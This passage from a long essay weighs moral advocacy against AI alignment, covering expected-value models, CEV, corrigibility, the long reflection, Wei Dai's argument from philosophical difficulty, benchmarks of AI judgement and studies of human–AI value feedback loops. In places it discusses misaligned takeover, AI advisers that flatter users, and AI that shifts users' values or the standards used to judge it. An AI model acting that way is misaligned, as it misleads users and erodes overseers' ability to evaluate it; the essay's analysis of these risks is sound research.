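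Progress on either kind of work makes the other more valuable. Starting from the first row, raising *a* by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the expected value, and raising *q* by 0.1 adds 0.05. Doing both adds 0.08, which is more than the sum of 0.07. If engineers raised *a* to 0.9, raising *q* by 0.01 would add 0.009 instead of 0.005. Moral advocates therefore have good reason to hope that alignment researchers succeed.

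Anthis suggests that moral circle work could still have some effect if superintelligence comes too soon for alignment to be solved. But a low *a* also reduces the value of that work. Very short timelines might make both alignment work and moral circle work look unpromising.

The value of unaligned futures matters because an unaligned AI might create sentient workers to pursue its goal rather than leave the universe empty. If their lives were bad enough, as in the fourth row, preventing misalignment would become more valuable than improving values. If an unaligned AI would produce a fairly good future, alignment would matter less.

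In the last row the aligned future is worse than nothing, so alignment work does harm, as it does whenever *q* is lower than *u*. People who care mainly about suffering could find that *q* is lower. According to Anthis, a speculative breakdown by Tomasik weakly suggests that aligned AI would cause more suffering in expectation than unaligned AI. Most people would judge the two futures very differently, which is one reason a campaign to improve *q* can turn into a dispute about what *q* measures.

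The model leaves out how hard it is to raise *a* or *q* by a point. It also treats *a* and *q* as independent, although a society that cared more about the beings AI might harm could also insist on safer engineering.

### Surviving and flourishing

*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) uses a similar model, approximating the expected value of the future as the product of Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction, AI takeover or something else. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss.

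In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates the argument with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future that is 10% as good as the best feasible one, figures close to his own view. Eliminating every threat to survival would then add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future the best feasible one would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. If survival were 95% likely and the surviving future 5% as good as the best, the ratio would be 361. With 99% and 1%, it would be 9,801.

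These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which no one can fund. To decide where the next dollar should go, it is more useful to compare single percentage points. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, a point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as a point of Surviving. Work on survival is therefore still the better use of a dollar if it gains more than eight times as many points as work on flourishing would. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

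He adds a point from Trammell that also applies to alignment. A world that needs rescuing from catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated, so its future after the rescue is probably worse than average, which lowers the value of the rescue. There is no similar reason to expect that worlds where advocates improve people's values are unusually likely to be destroyed.

The case for spreading better values now depends on how bad the default future is. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think that excellent futures are a narrow target. They contrast this with "easy eutopia", the view that many different paths would lead a surviving society to a near-best future, even if it didn't aim for one. If easy eutopia were true and Flourishing were 90%, raising Surviving by one percentage point would be worth slightly more than raising Flourishing by one. MacAskill thinks that even a society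 like ours without its obvious flaws might fall far short of the best futures. Someone who thinks such a society would be close to the best possible should put Flourishing much higher.

*Better Futures* gives less support to moral advocacy than a reader might conclude from its numbers, because flourishing covers much more than values. MacAskill's proposals include setting rules for the use of space and preventing a small group from seizing power. He also thinks that committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake, which rules out a campaign like Bob's. He would rather help society reach viatopia, a state from which it could find a near-best future for itself.

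### When advocates cancel each other out

Bob's plan looks worse once his opponents adopt it too. Suppose one group raises a million dollars to promote gun control and another raises the same amount to oppose it. If they are equally persuasive, they have spent two million dollars and changed nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2008 that such groups cancel out their donations and give the money to a cause they both support.

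In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies this kind of reasoning to long-term values. He thinks changing them would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Groups that spread opposing values are playing a zero-sum game, and would all do better by cooperating. He also expects people's values to converge as they reflect, because the range of human values is not very broad. He has guessed that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on far-future values. That tenfold reduction would cancel the low end of the advantage Tomasik claimed for winning converts.

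*Considerations for growing the pie* quotes Christiano on the choice between enlarging the total that everyone shares ("growing the pie") and enlarging one's own share. It adds that people who work on widely supported goals get more help, and that anyone trying to gain influence for their own values might be wrong about those values. Growing the pie still includes some work on values, such as protecting public deliberation and promoting good reflection. The post also accepts that a group may need to put some resources into defending its share.

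Christiano's essay partly changed Tomasik's mind. Tomasik now disagrees with his 2013 argument insofar as it encourages defection in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but both lose if both do. He still thinks people should welcome logical arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they care about. He objects to pure self-promotion because it uses up resources that could go to projects everyone benefits from.

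Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, a 2017 essay, makes seven replies to the zero-sum objection. They vary in strength.

1. Much advocacy harms nobody. Baumann thinks that even people who disagree with effective altruism or a wider moral circle lose little when others adopt them, especially if those others would otherwise have been selfish. This underrates the losses. Poultry companies would lose business, and earlier members of the circle may have to share what they have.
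2. Altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimise total welfare, for instance. But people who want different things from the same AI are still partly in competition.
3. Advocacy can help people reflect. Baumann separates giving people arguments, which leads them towards views they would endorse after careful thought, from merely promoting a view. Only promotion is uncooperative. This is his best reply, and it leaves a large role for advocates who argue honestly.
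4. Even promotion gives people more values to choose from. That is true of an unfamiliar view such as concern for digital minds, but the hundredth advertisement for a familiar view adds very little.
5. A zero-sum game doesn't oblige anyone to cooperate, since defection can be rational. Baumann immediately qualifies this: groups meet repeatedly, so cooperation is probably a good strategy anyway.
6. Politics already works this way. Parties campaign for their own values and then compromise in parliament. This is fairly robust, but by the time they compromise they have already spent the campaign money.
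7. The objection overlaps with the worry that controversial advocacy provokes opposition, so critics shouldn't count both in full. This is correct, but it does not answer either of them.

Separating argument from promotion raises the question of who decides which is which. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) contrasts evidence and clear thought experiments with underhanded methods such as deceptive images and ominous music. Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind, even with good arguments. He grants that persuading Joe would technically harm him. But he thinks a compromise between Joe and the opponents of slavery would be more than 99% against slavery, because the opponents have far more power.

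That answer works today but would have failed in 1800. A compromise based on power would have given the planters most of what they wanted, because the slaves had little power to bargain with. Chickens have none, and digital minds may have none either. Christiano's objection is persuasive when every affected group has its own advocates. But a compromise among everyone else may ignore a group that can't bargain, and advocacy for that group does more than move support from one faction to another.

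### Would wider concern prevent a bad future?

Gregory Lewis objected forcefully to Anthis's essay, although he had given the Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish it. Lewis doubts that many AI dystopias would depend on which beings the designers care about. Designers who ignore animals might still build an AI that learns values well enough to avoid repeating their mistake. Designers who care about every sentient being might be selfish or unreflective in other ways, lose an arms race, or make a technical error. Lewis thinks that ranking wider concern alongside alignment requires a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", in which only people free from sin can create an AI that doesn't err.

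The objection can change which goal is worth more in the simple model. With *a* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, making the aligned future perfect would add 0.4 to the expected value, while making alignment certain would add 0.1. But if wider moral concern alone would close only a tenth of the gap between 0.2 and a perfect future, with the rest depending on other improvements, it would add 0.04, which is less than solving alignment would add.

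Still, wider concern can matter a lot even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient. How much it matters depends partly on how an AI acquires its values. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes AI that satisfies human preferences, so animals would count to the extent that humans care about them. An AI designed this way would directly inherit the public's indifference to animals.

A design based on what people would want after further reflection might avoid this. One reader of Anthis's essay argued that moral advocacy is needed only if designers could be persuaded to widen their concern, don't want to be persuaded, and build an AI that respects that wish. The reader thought this combination implausible. Anthis replied that designers may never raise the subject even if they don't actively resist it, and that the result of reflection can depend on the values people start with.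 Nobody has shown how strong that dependence is. If it is weak, work on good methods of reflection could replace much of the advocacy.

Lewis also doubts that campaigns to help animals now would influence AI the most. If the designers' attitudes are what matter, he suggests, a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind might do more than abolishing factory farming. Anthis still prefers farmed-animal campaigns, because factory farms resemble the futures he fears, in which most of society ignores vast numbers of sentient beings.

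### Persuading the few who shape AI

The petting zoo was partly a joke, but others have seriously proposed the idea behind it. Baumann suggests that advocates influence the values of the people who shape technology. Anthis considers trying to give AI decision-makers wide moral circles even if the rest of society lags behind.

Persuading a few hundred people is much faster than persuading a few hundred million, which matters if superintelligence is close. Scher and colleagues expect that one to ten people would control it on the present path, so persuading those few could have an enormous effect. They might not need to care very much. Baumann points out that stunning animals before slaughter and basic welfare laws prevent much of the suffering that would otherwise occur, although society cares little about farm animals. Similarly, a developer with only mild concern for digital minds might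 adopt protections that cost little. But people who love dogs often do nothing for pigs, so concern for familiar minds may not extend to digital ones.

Anthis expects direct outreach to AI researchers to seem aggressive and provoke a backlash. He also doubts that advocates can move researchers far from the views of their friends and the wider society. If he is right, even a campaign aimed at researchers depends on public opinion.

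A successful campaign would have a problem of legitimacy, since a few advocates and developers would be making choices for billions of people without their agreement. In the slaveholding society of 1800, an abolitionist who converted the two engineers in charge of the AI might have freed every slave without changing another mind. That would have been wonderful, but a planter with the same access could have made slavery permanent. Christiano's worry is also greater here, because every faction would be competing for the same few people's attention.

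Leaving developers alone would not solve the problem, because they would still build AI according to their existing values. Advocates can make their case in public, where others can reply, though this still gives outsiders no vote. They can also limit their requests, for example by asking a developer to keep the treatment of digital minds open to correction. This takes less choice away from everyone else than asking for one permanent answer, even if that answer would be right.

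## The case for aligning AI first and settling values afterwards

Supporters of deferral would postpone most moral questions, including how to treat digital minds, until engineers can build a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend. They consider alignment more urgent because a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence would permanently prevent people from acting on any values, good or bad. They argue that people with poor values who controlled an aligned superintelligence could still change their minds, and would have more time, more wealth and the superintelligence's advice to help them.

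It is often sensible to put off work that AI will soon be able to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of searching by hand for new drugs. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, the search makes a difference only until that AI arrives. The same might be true of work in moral philosophy.

The strength of the argument depends on how much an aligned AI would later improve people's values. In the simple model from the case for moral advocacy, the future is worth *a* × *q*, where *a* is the chance that AI is aligned and *q* is the value of the future if it is. Suppose *q* would equal *s* if people never revised their present values, and that with the AI's help they later close a share *d* of the gap between *s* and 1. Then *q* = *s* + *d* × (1 − *s*). The table uses invented numbers, *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2.

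| *d* | *q* | Gain from one point of *a* | Gain from one point of *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The two gains are equal when *d* is about 0.23. If a point of each requires the same resources, someone who expects aligned AI to close much more than a quarter of the shortfall should prefer alignment work.

But *d* depends on people as well as on AI. The planters of 1800 could have had an excellent moral adviser and never asked it about slavery. If, in the last row, work that raises *s* by a point also raises *d* by a point, because it makes people more willing to reconsider, the gain is about 0.005 instead of 0.001. So even a firm believer in deferral has some reason to work now on people's willingness to change their minds.

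### Three ways to postpone the question

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, proposed leaving the moral thinking to the AI. Instead of programming in a list of values, engineers would have it act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. Yudkowsky's simplest example involves two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, and giving him box B would respect his volition. CEV extends this idea to everyone, and to much harder choices:

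1. The AI studies what people want now and how their minds work.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.
3. It looks for wishes on which these predictions agree. It holds back where they conflict or where the prediction is very uncertain, and it needs more agreement to do something than to refrain from doing it.
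4. It acts on what remains.

Much of CEV's attraction is that someone in 1800 could have supported it without opposing slavery. If a planter had grown up among the people he enslaved and known what they knew, he might have wanted to free them, but nobody can be sure. If the extrapolated planters had still wanted slaves, humanity's extrapolated wishes would have conflicted, and an AI that acts only where those wishes agree might have left slavery in place.

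The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses CEV in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of what he calls indirect normativity. People choose a process for finding values and let the AI carry it out, rather than choosing the values themselves, because a superintelligence would probably reason better than they do. The AI could instead be told to do whatever is morally right. That avoids relying on human wishes, but people might hate the result. If morality turned out to require as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert everyone into something like Bob's utilitronium. Bostrom therefore also considers an AI that follows humanity's CEV but takes only actions that morality permits.

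Indirect normativity postpones many moral questions, but engineers would still have to settle a few difficult ones first, including what counts as a faithful extrapolation and whether to extrapolate the wishes of animals and digital minds as well as those of humans. They would also have trouble checking the result, because a correct extrapolation could look as strange to people today as a faulty one.

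A corrigible AI leaves the moral thinking to people. Engineers need to make it carry out instructions as people meant them and stop when told. People can then take moral questions one at a time, ask the AI for help, and reverse decisions they regret. Such an AI is much easier to get right than CEV, and mistakes are less likely to be final. Yudkowsky himself later advised against attempting CEV with the first superintelligence. But whoever can correct an AI can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. A public that found a true moral conclusion repugnant could demand this.

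The third version is the long reflection, which Toby Ord and William MacAskill have defended. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level and keep it there. Then they reflect on what kind of future would be best, for as long as they need. They commit to a particular future only after this reflection. In the earlier argument for a moratorium, the reflection came before superintelligence, but it could also come afterwards, with aligned AI keeping the peace and helping people think.

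Someone would have to stop everyone else from acting before the reflection was over. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would take an extremely powerful world government. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill acknowledges a related paradox, that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent the lock-in of values. A narrower agreement might be more realistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary rule against sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval. Such probes could reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade, and whoever arrived first might be able to hold those systems indefinitely. The rule would leave people free to do almost anything else while they decided how to divide up the stars.

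### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai doubts that any of these routes is safe. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which Dai published in 2019, starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. Dai could at first think of three ways for AI to go well in this respect, and other people later suggested two more:

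1. People solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve *metaphilosophy*, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. They program that into the AI, and it solves the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before space settlement. People then reflect for thousands or millions of years, perhaps with help from AI.
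5. AIs are corrigible to their users, and some users care about philosophy. Their AIs keep them safe and secure their share of the universe until they find the answers.

CEV is closest to the third scenario. Dai claims that something is likely to go wrong along the way, not that any of the five scenarios is impossible. Companies and countries compete, coordination is difficult, and people have safety problems of their own. Human moral judgement developed in a narrow range of situations and may fail outside them, much as an AI can fail on inputs unlike its training data.

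One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list was open to additions, and that people had tried for years without finding an easy route, which was evidence that the problem is hard. The same reader objected more persuasively that people might handle moral questions well enough without solving them. The reader compared this to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, which makes extremely precise predictions although physicists have never made its mathematics fully consistent.

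Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of this, but thought it unwise to rely on luck when the stakes are so high, and guessed that people would probably need at least a hundred years. We could reasonably expect a shorter wait if the aim is only to avoid terrible mistakes. Dai's estimate partly reflects concern about very large and unfamiliar opportunities, such as influencing other universes, and someone who would be satisfied with many happy lives has fewer questions to answer.

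Dai's other worry is that even an aligned AI could corrupt people's values while they are still looking for the answers. This could be deliberate, as when a government uses an obedient AI to manipulate its citizens. It could also be accidental if, for example, a user asks an AI for advice on a thousand moral choices and each time gets the argument they are most likely to find convincing. The user could end up with values they would once have rejected for good reasons, and would see nothing wrong because they would be judging the change by their new values.

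### Can a corrigible AI help with philosophy?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed with Dai that the problem seemed real and that almost nobody was working on it. But Shah was most optimistic about the fifth scenario, and thought it would "just work" if engineers solved alignment and enough of the people overseeing AI cared about philosophy.

Dai answered that those people would also need protection from corruption. Shah thought deliberate corruption was mainly an incentive problem for policy to address. As for accidental corruption, cautious overseers could tell the AI they worried about it, and a corrigible AI would then try to avoid it.

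Dai saw three gaps in this plan. AI companies compete for customers, so an AI may have to obey incautious users. If it obeys a few overseers instead, those people gain enormous power, which could corrupt them in the ordinary way. And an AI that is unsure what its overseers want has to ask them, but the questions might change what they value. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back the risky questions and first help people develop a theory of value corruption. That would work only if the AI could recognise a risky question without the theory, and if nothing urgent depended on the answer.

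Shah also asked why anyone should start working on metaphilosophy now, even if it is promising, when people could work on it later with a corrigible AI and should find it easier then. Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI built by people who had made little progress on it probably wouldn't help much. Dai also argued that any corruption that happened before they solved it would probably be permanent.

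Shah distinguished two possible meanings of the first answer. It could mean that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI whatever people do today, which gives them no reason to start early. Or it could mean that AI can't help *because* people neglected the subject beforehand, and Shah saw no argument for that. This is a good reply to the claim as Dai first put it, but it doesn't affect the claim about permanent corruption, which gives people a reason to start early even if AI would eventually be an excellent philosopher.

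The disagreement was then about whether a corrigible AI could help people with hard philosophical questions at all, which Shah called a crux. Shah expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, and noted that it could learn from the large amount of philosophical writing online. Dai replied that science has even more writing, and also has experiments. An engineer can test a model of a bridge that an AI designed, but a philosopher has no similar test for an AI's theory of justice, and may not be able to tell whether the AI is helping or leading everyone astray. Companies also have more reason to pay for technical ability than for philosophical ability.

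Shah accepted that experiments give technology an advantage when AI works on the problems directly. Shah also removed the optimistic sentence from the newsletter for lack of good arguments, but remained optimistic. One reason Shah gave for this optimism was that, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has led people's values astray. Shah immediately noted that this argument is weakened by the fact that if our ancestors' values had become corrupted, we would have inherited those values and would approve of the result.

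Dai had a similar exchange in 2025 with a philosopher who had moved into AI safety full-time. The philosopher agreed that Dai's questions mattered but thought that nobody was likely to answer them soon. Each question has a large literature, and a serious attempt to answer one usually takes a book. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the foundations of ethics, and convinced few colleagues. In population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some unwelcome implication.

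The philosopher therefore preferred to wait for smarter AI. A corrigible assistant could map a whole debate, including every position, the objections to each, the replies to those objections and so on. It would not need any philosophical views of its own to do this. Human philosophers often spend a lifetime working on a small part of such a map, and later philosophers can't fully trust even that part.

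Dai pointed out that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, five rounds of debate end in 243 replies and ten rounds end in 59,049. Someone has to decide which branches deserve attention, and that already takes philosophical judgement. Even philosophers who have read the same arguments reach different conclusions. Busy people would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion for them, especially if faster technological change kept raising urgent new moral questions.

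A complete map would still be valuable. It could show a voter a new objection to the usual defence of factory farming, or show a philosopher that someone refuted a promising idea in 1974. But it wouldn't show either of them how much weight an objection deserves. How much Dai's worry matters therefore depends on whether moral error comes mostly from missing arguments or from weighing them badly. Slaveholders in 1800 had both problems. Many had heard the case for abolition and had a financial interest in giving it little weight.

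Another participant in the 2025 exchange argued instead that if these problems are too hard to solve in time, people should slow AI down. The philosopher replied that this would follow if solving them beforehand greatly improved the future's prospects. Both sides agreed on the smaller step of explaining the problems more clearly to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. Dai hoped this would encourage caution before AI arrives, and the philosopher hoped it would lead people to ask later AIs about the problems.

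### When waiting is a mistake

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for aligned superintelligence, and describe several conditions under which others can't. They had a wide range of problems in mind, from space law to new weapons, but the same conditions can be used to decide which work on values can wait.

Some problems arise before AI is able to solve them. AI may disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use it to manage the disruption. People could also use AI of only intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company, and would then have no reason to ask a later superintelligence how to share power. This makes the values of people likely to hold power during the transition a priority. Their honesty and restraint will matter immediately, but nobody needs to settle population ethics to get through it.

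Some other problems must be prevented early even though they would arise late. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its staff with fresh copies so that their loyalty never wavered. Two countries could have machines enforce a treaty permanently, even if both came to regret it. MacAskill and Moorhouse count value lock-in among the problems where the chance to act may pass before superintelligence can help. People can oppose permanent commitments without agreeing about what is good, but they have to care about keeping their options open before someone offers them a commitment they like.

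Technology that changes people's preferences is a harder case. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to come late and see limited value in preparing for it now. But they describe a religious believer who uses it to make their own faith, and their children's, much harder to change. If many people wanted to do this, an aligned superintelligence would help them unless it had reasons or orders to refuse. The technical details may be safe to leave until later, but people's attitudes to using the technology on children seem worth discussing earlier.

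Early decisions can also set precedents. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with little change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new agreements by about 2027. The first laws on digital minds could last as long, and so could the first standards for how an AI adviser should behave when a user asks for help with something selfish. A fairly small number of officials and developers usually make these decisions, which is a stronger reason to put good arguments to them at the right moment than to run a campaign aimed at everyone.

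The broadest reason to start aligning a population's values early is that change takes time. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, and people can learn only at human speed, however good their teacher is. A population's values probably change more slowly still. But the delay matters only if people will need the new values soon. If a society can safely spend a century deciding whether to settle other galaxies, it doesn't need to hurry just because opinions take forty years to change, though uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive complicates the choice.

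People will make some agreements only while they don't know who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of reaching superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, so each could promise to share if it wins. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to make the promise. For the same reason, rival religions or political movements could agree now that none of them will impose its values on the rest.

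Such an agreement can leave out beings that can't bargain, just as a compromise based on power can. Nobody today expects to end up as an animal, so work to include animals has to come before the agreement or form part of it.

Early work can also improve the help people get later. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI advisers to reach many people, but they warn that some might flatter users by confirming what they already think. A flattering adviser would leave *d* close to zero for anyone who started with bad values. Teaching AI to raise uncomfortable considerations is technical work, so here an engineer may do more for people's future values than a campaigner.

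### Tests of AI judgement

The case for deferral assumes that AI will be good at answering questions whose answers nobody can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested a related ability, judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. An AI passed on a pair if it preferred the same proposal as the researchers.

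The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5's score was only slightly above what chance could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that models with strong general ability do not reliably have this kind of judgement, but the sample is too small to rank the models against each other.

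The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because the researchers who made the labels talked to each other before giving their final scores and the models did not. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements after discussion, and the required gap in scores raised it to 77%. Some early disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. So *TASTE* compares AI with researchers' views after discussion, on questions where they mostly agree. An ordinary researcher working alone might not do much better than the best AI.

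Philosophical arguments are closer to moral questions than research proposals are. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined three tests of how well AI models reason about them. In the largest, which makes up 60% of the index, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and their ratings are compared with experts'. The second test checks whether a model contradicts itself, for example by rating "A and B" more probable than "A". In the third, models answer questions about decision theory that have definite answers.

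| Test | Guessing | Best model | Human agreement or estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | 0 | 73.6 | About 91 |
| Decision-theory questions within the index | 40% | 98% | About 100% |

These results are more encouraging for deferral. Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on the test of arguments by about August 2027. However, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. Other experts' ratings agreed fairly well with Cooper's, but a model could score highly by learning the taste of a small group of people with similar training.

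Consistency doesn't show that a model has good values, either. A slaveholder who gave the same answer to every version of a question about slavery would pass a consistency test. The scored decision-theory questions also leave out the hardest disagreements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says a further set of questions has no objectively correct answers and doesn't count towards the score. One concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if they expect you to leave a second box behind. Models can calculate what each theory of rational choice recommends, but no test can mark them on which theory they should accept. Moral questions, too, often involve both working out what a theory recommends and deciding which theory to accept.

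AI may also be weak at originality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of four research communities in computing. It reports that experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the AI ones less likely to succeed than human papers, and that the AI ideas no human paper shared did worst. If the same is true in ethics, an AI might be good at setting out known positions but poor at finding the neglected one that a society most needs to hear.

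Experts must judge research proposals, like moral questions, without an answer key, and they often disagree at first and agree more after discussion. But someone can eventually carry out a research proposal and see whether it works, and the researchers in *TASTE* broadly agreed on what the research was for. People who disagree about factory farming may want different things, and some of them would lose money if they changed their minds. AI has advantages too, since it can draw on far more moral argument than any one person could read, and it doesn't make money from farming.

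A test of moral judgement would therefore need a standard other than agreement with experts. Researchers could have an AI discuss a moral question with people who start on opposite sides, then show them the best objections to whatever they concluded. If both sides still endorsed their conclusions a year later, and thought the AI had treated their original views fairly, that would be some evidence that it had helped them reason. Agreement straight after the conversation would be much weaker evidence, because a manipulative AI could produce it too.

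## The case for working on both together

Settling a population's values before building AI works only if those values don't change once people start using it. Aligning AI first has a similar weakness, because people's values may change while engineers are still aligning AI with them. Some researchers therefore want to work on both at once. They claim that AI already changes the values people want it to follow, so nobody can finish one task before starting the other.

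### How the loop works

Developers train a language model on text people wrote and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Millions of people then use the model for advice, drafts and explanations, and some of them change their opinions slightly as a result. Those people write new text and judge new answers, which developers use to train the next model.

An AI's actions may change the preferences and values that people later use to judge it, which is one result of this loop that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls *performative target shift*. For example, people who deal with AI constantly might slowly become more willing to let it act on its own. An AI that acted without asking would then seem better aligned to them than before, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

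People's values could drift a long way even if each new AI model closely matched them when tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's average view on some question is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each new model's view is two points higher than the average of the people it learned from. If using the model moves people a tenth of the way towards its view, their average rises by 0.2 points, and the next model learns from people with that new average. After 50 models the average would be 60, but comparing each model with the people of its day would have shown a gap of only two points every time.

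Families, churches and daily experience also influence people. If these pulled the average back towards 50 by 5% of the distance each time, it would level off at about 54. So the size of the drift depends on how much AI can change people's minds, how far models lean away from the people they learn from, and how strongly the rest of life pulls people back.

### Evidence for the whole loop

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the full feedback loop between people and AI in a laboratory. Fifty people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on those answers labeled the groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

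New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer and decided whether to change their own. They started with no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with the classifier, they initially answered "more sad" 56% of the time on average, and 61% by the last round. The bias did not grow this way when participants saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's.

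The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time. A classifier that can't tell the groups apart makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer. The same could happen with moral questions. If 53% of raters prefer one side of a dispute and training rewards a model for matching them, the model may take that side almost every time. Users would then see a narrow majority's opinion presented as settled.

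But the questions about faces had right answers, and people may defend their moral views more firmly than such guesses. Participants' judgements also improved when they worked with an accurate AI.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies how the feedback loop between people and AI could make a whole population confident and wrong. In its mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations, and an AI pools their opinions and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They therefore count some evidence twice, become more confident and pass that confidence back to the AI.

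Suppose there are *N* − 1 people and one AI. Let *λ*₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's opinion and *λ*₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Each pass from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so people become certain of a wrong answer. The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the answer will be.

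With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. This threshold is so low partly because every extra user adds to the AI's confidence. If the AI instead divided a total weight of 1 among its users, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Some people may trust it that much on medical questions, but probably fewer do on moral ones.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debate forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's opinions back to them. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence.

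Their evidence from real people is mixed. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion that users brought up in about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over a year, the variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. But when they followed individual heavy users, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant drop. People may also raise fewer subjects with a chatbot without changing their views on any of them.

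### How much ordinary AI moves people

The loop would matter most if models influenced people without anyone intending it. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned about three quarters of them to discuss policy proposals with one of six popular models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest chatted with a model about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

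The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of those participants said the chatbot had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 on questions about American politics, and by 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction. Some of the movement was probably noise, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

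The six models had very similar effects, so using several of them may not protect against a shared slant. But the conversations did not make people's opinions more alike. The spread grew by about 0.1 points, though not clearly more than among people who had talked about travel. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the lock-in hypothesis, at least for a single conversation.

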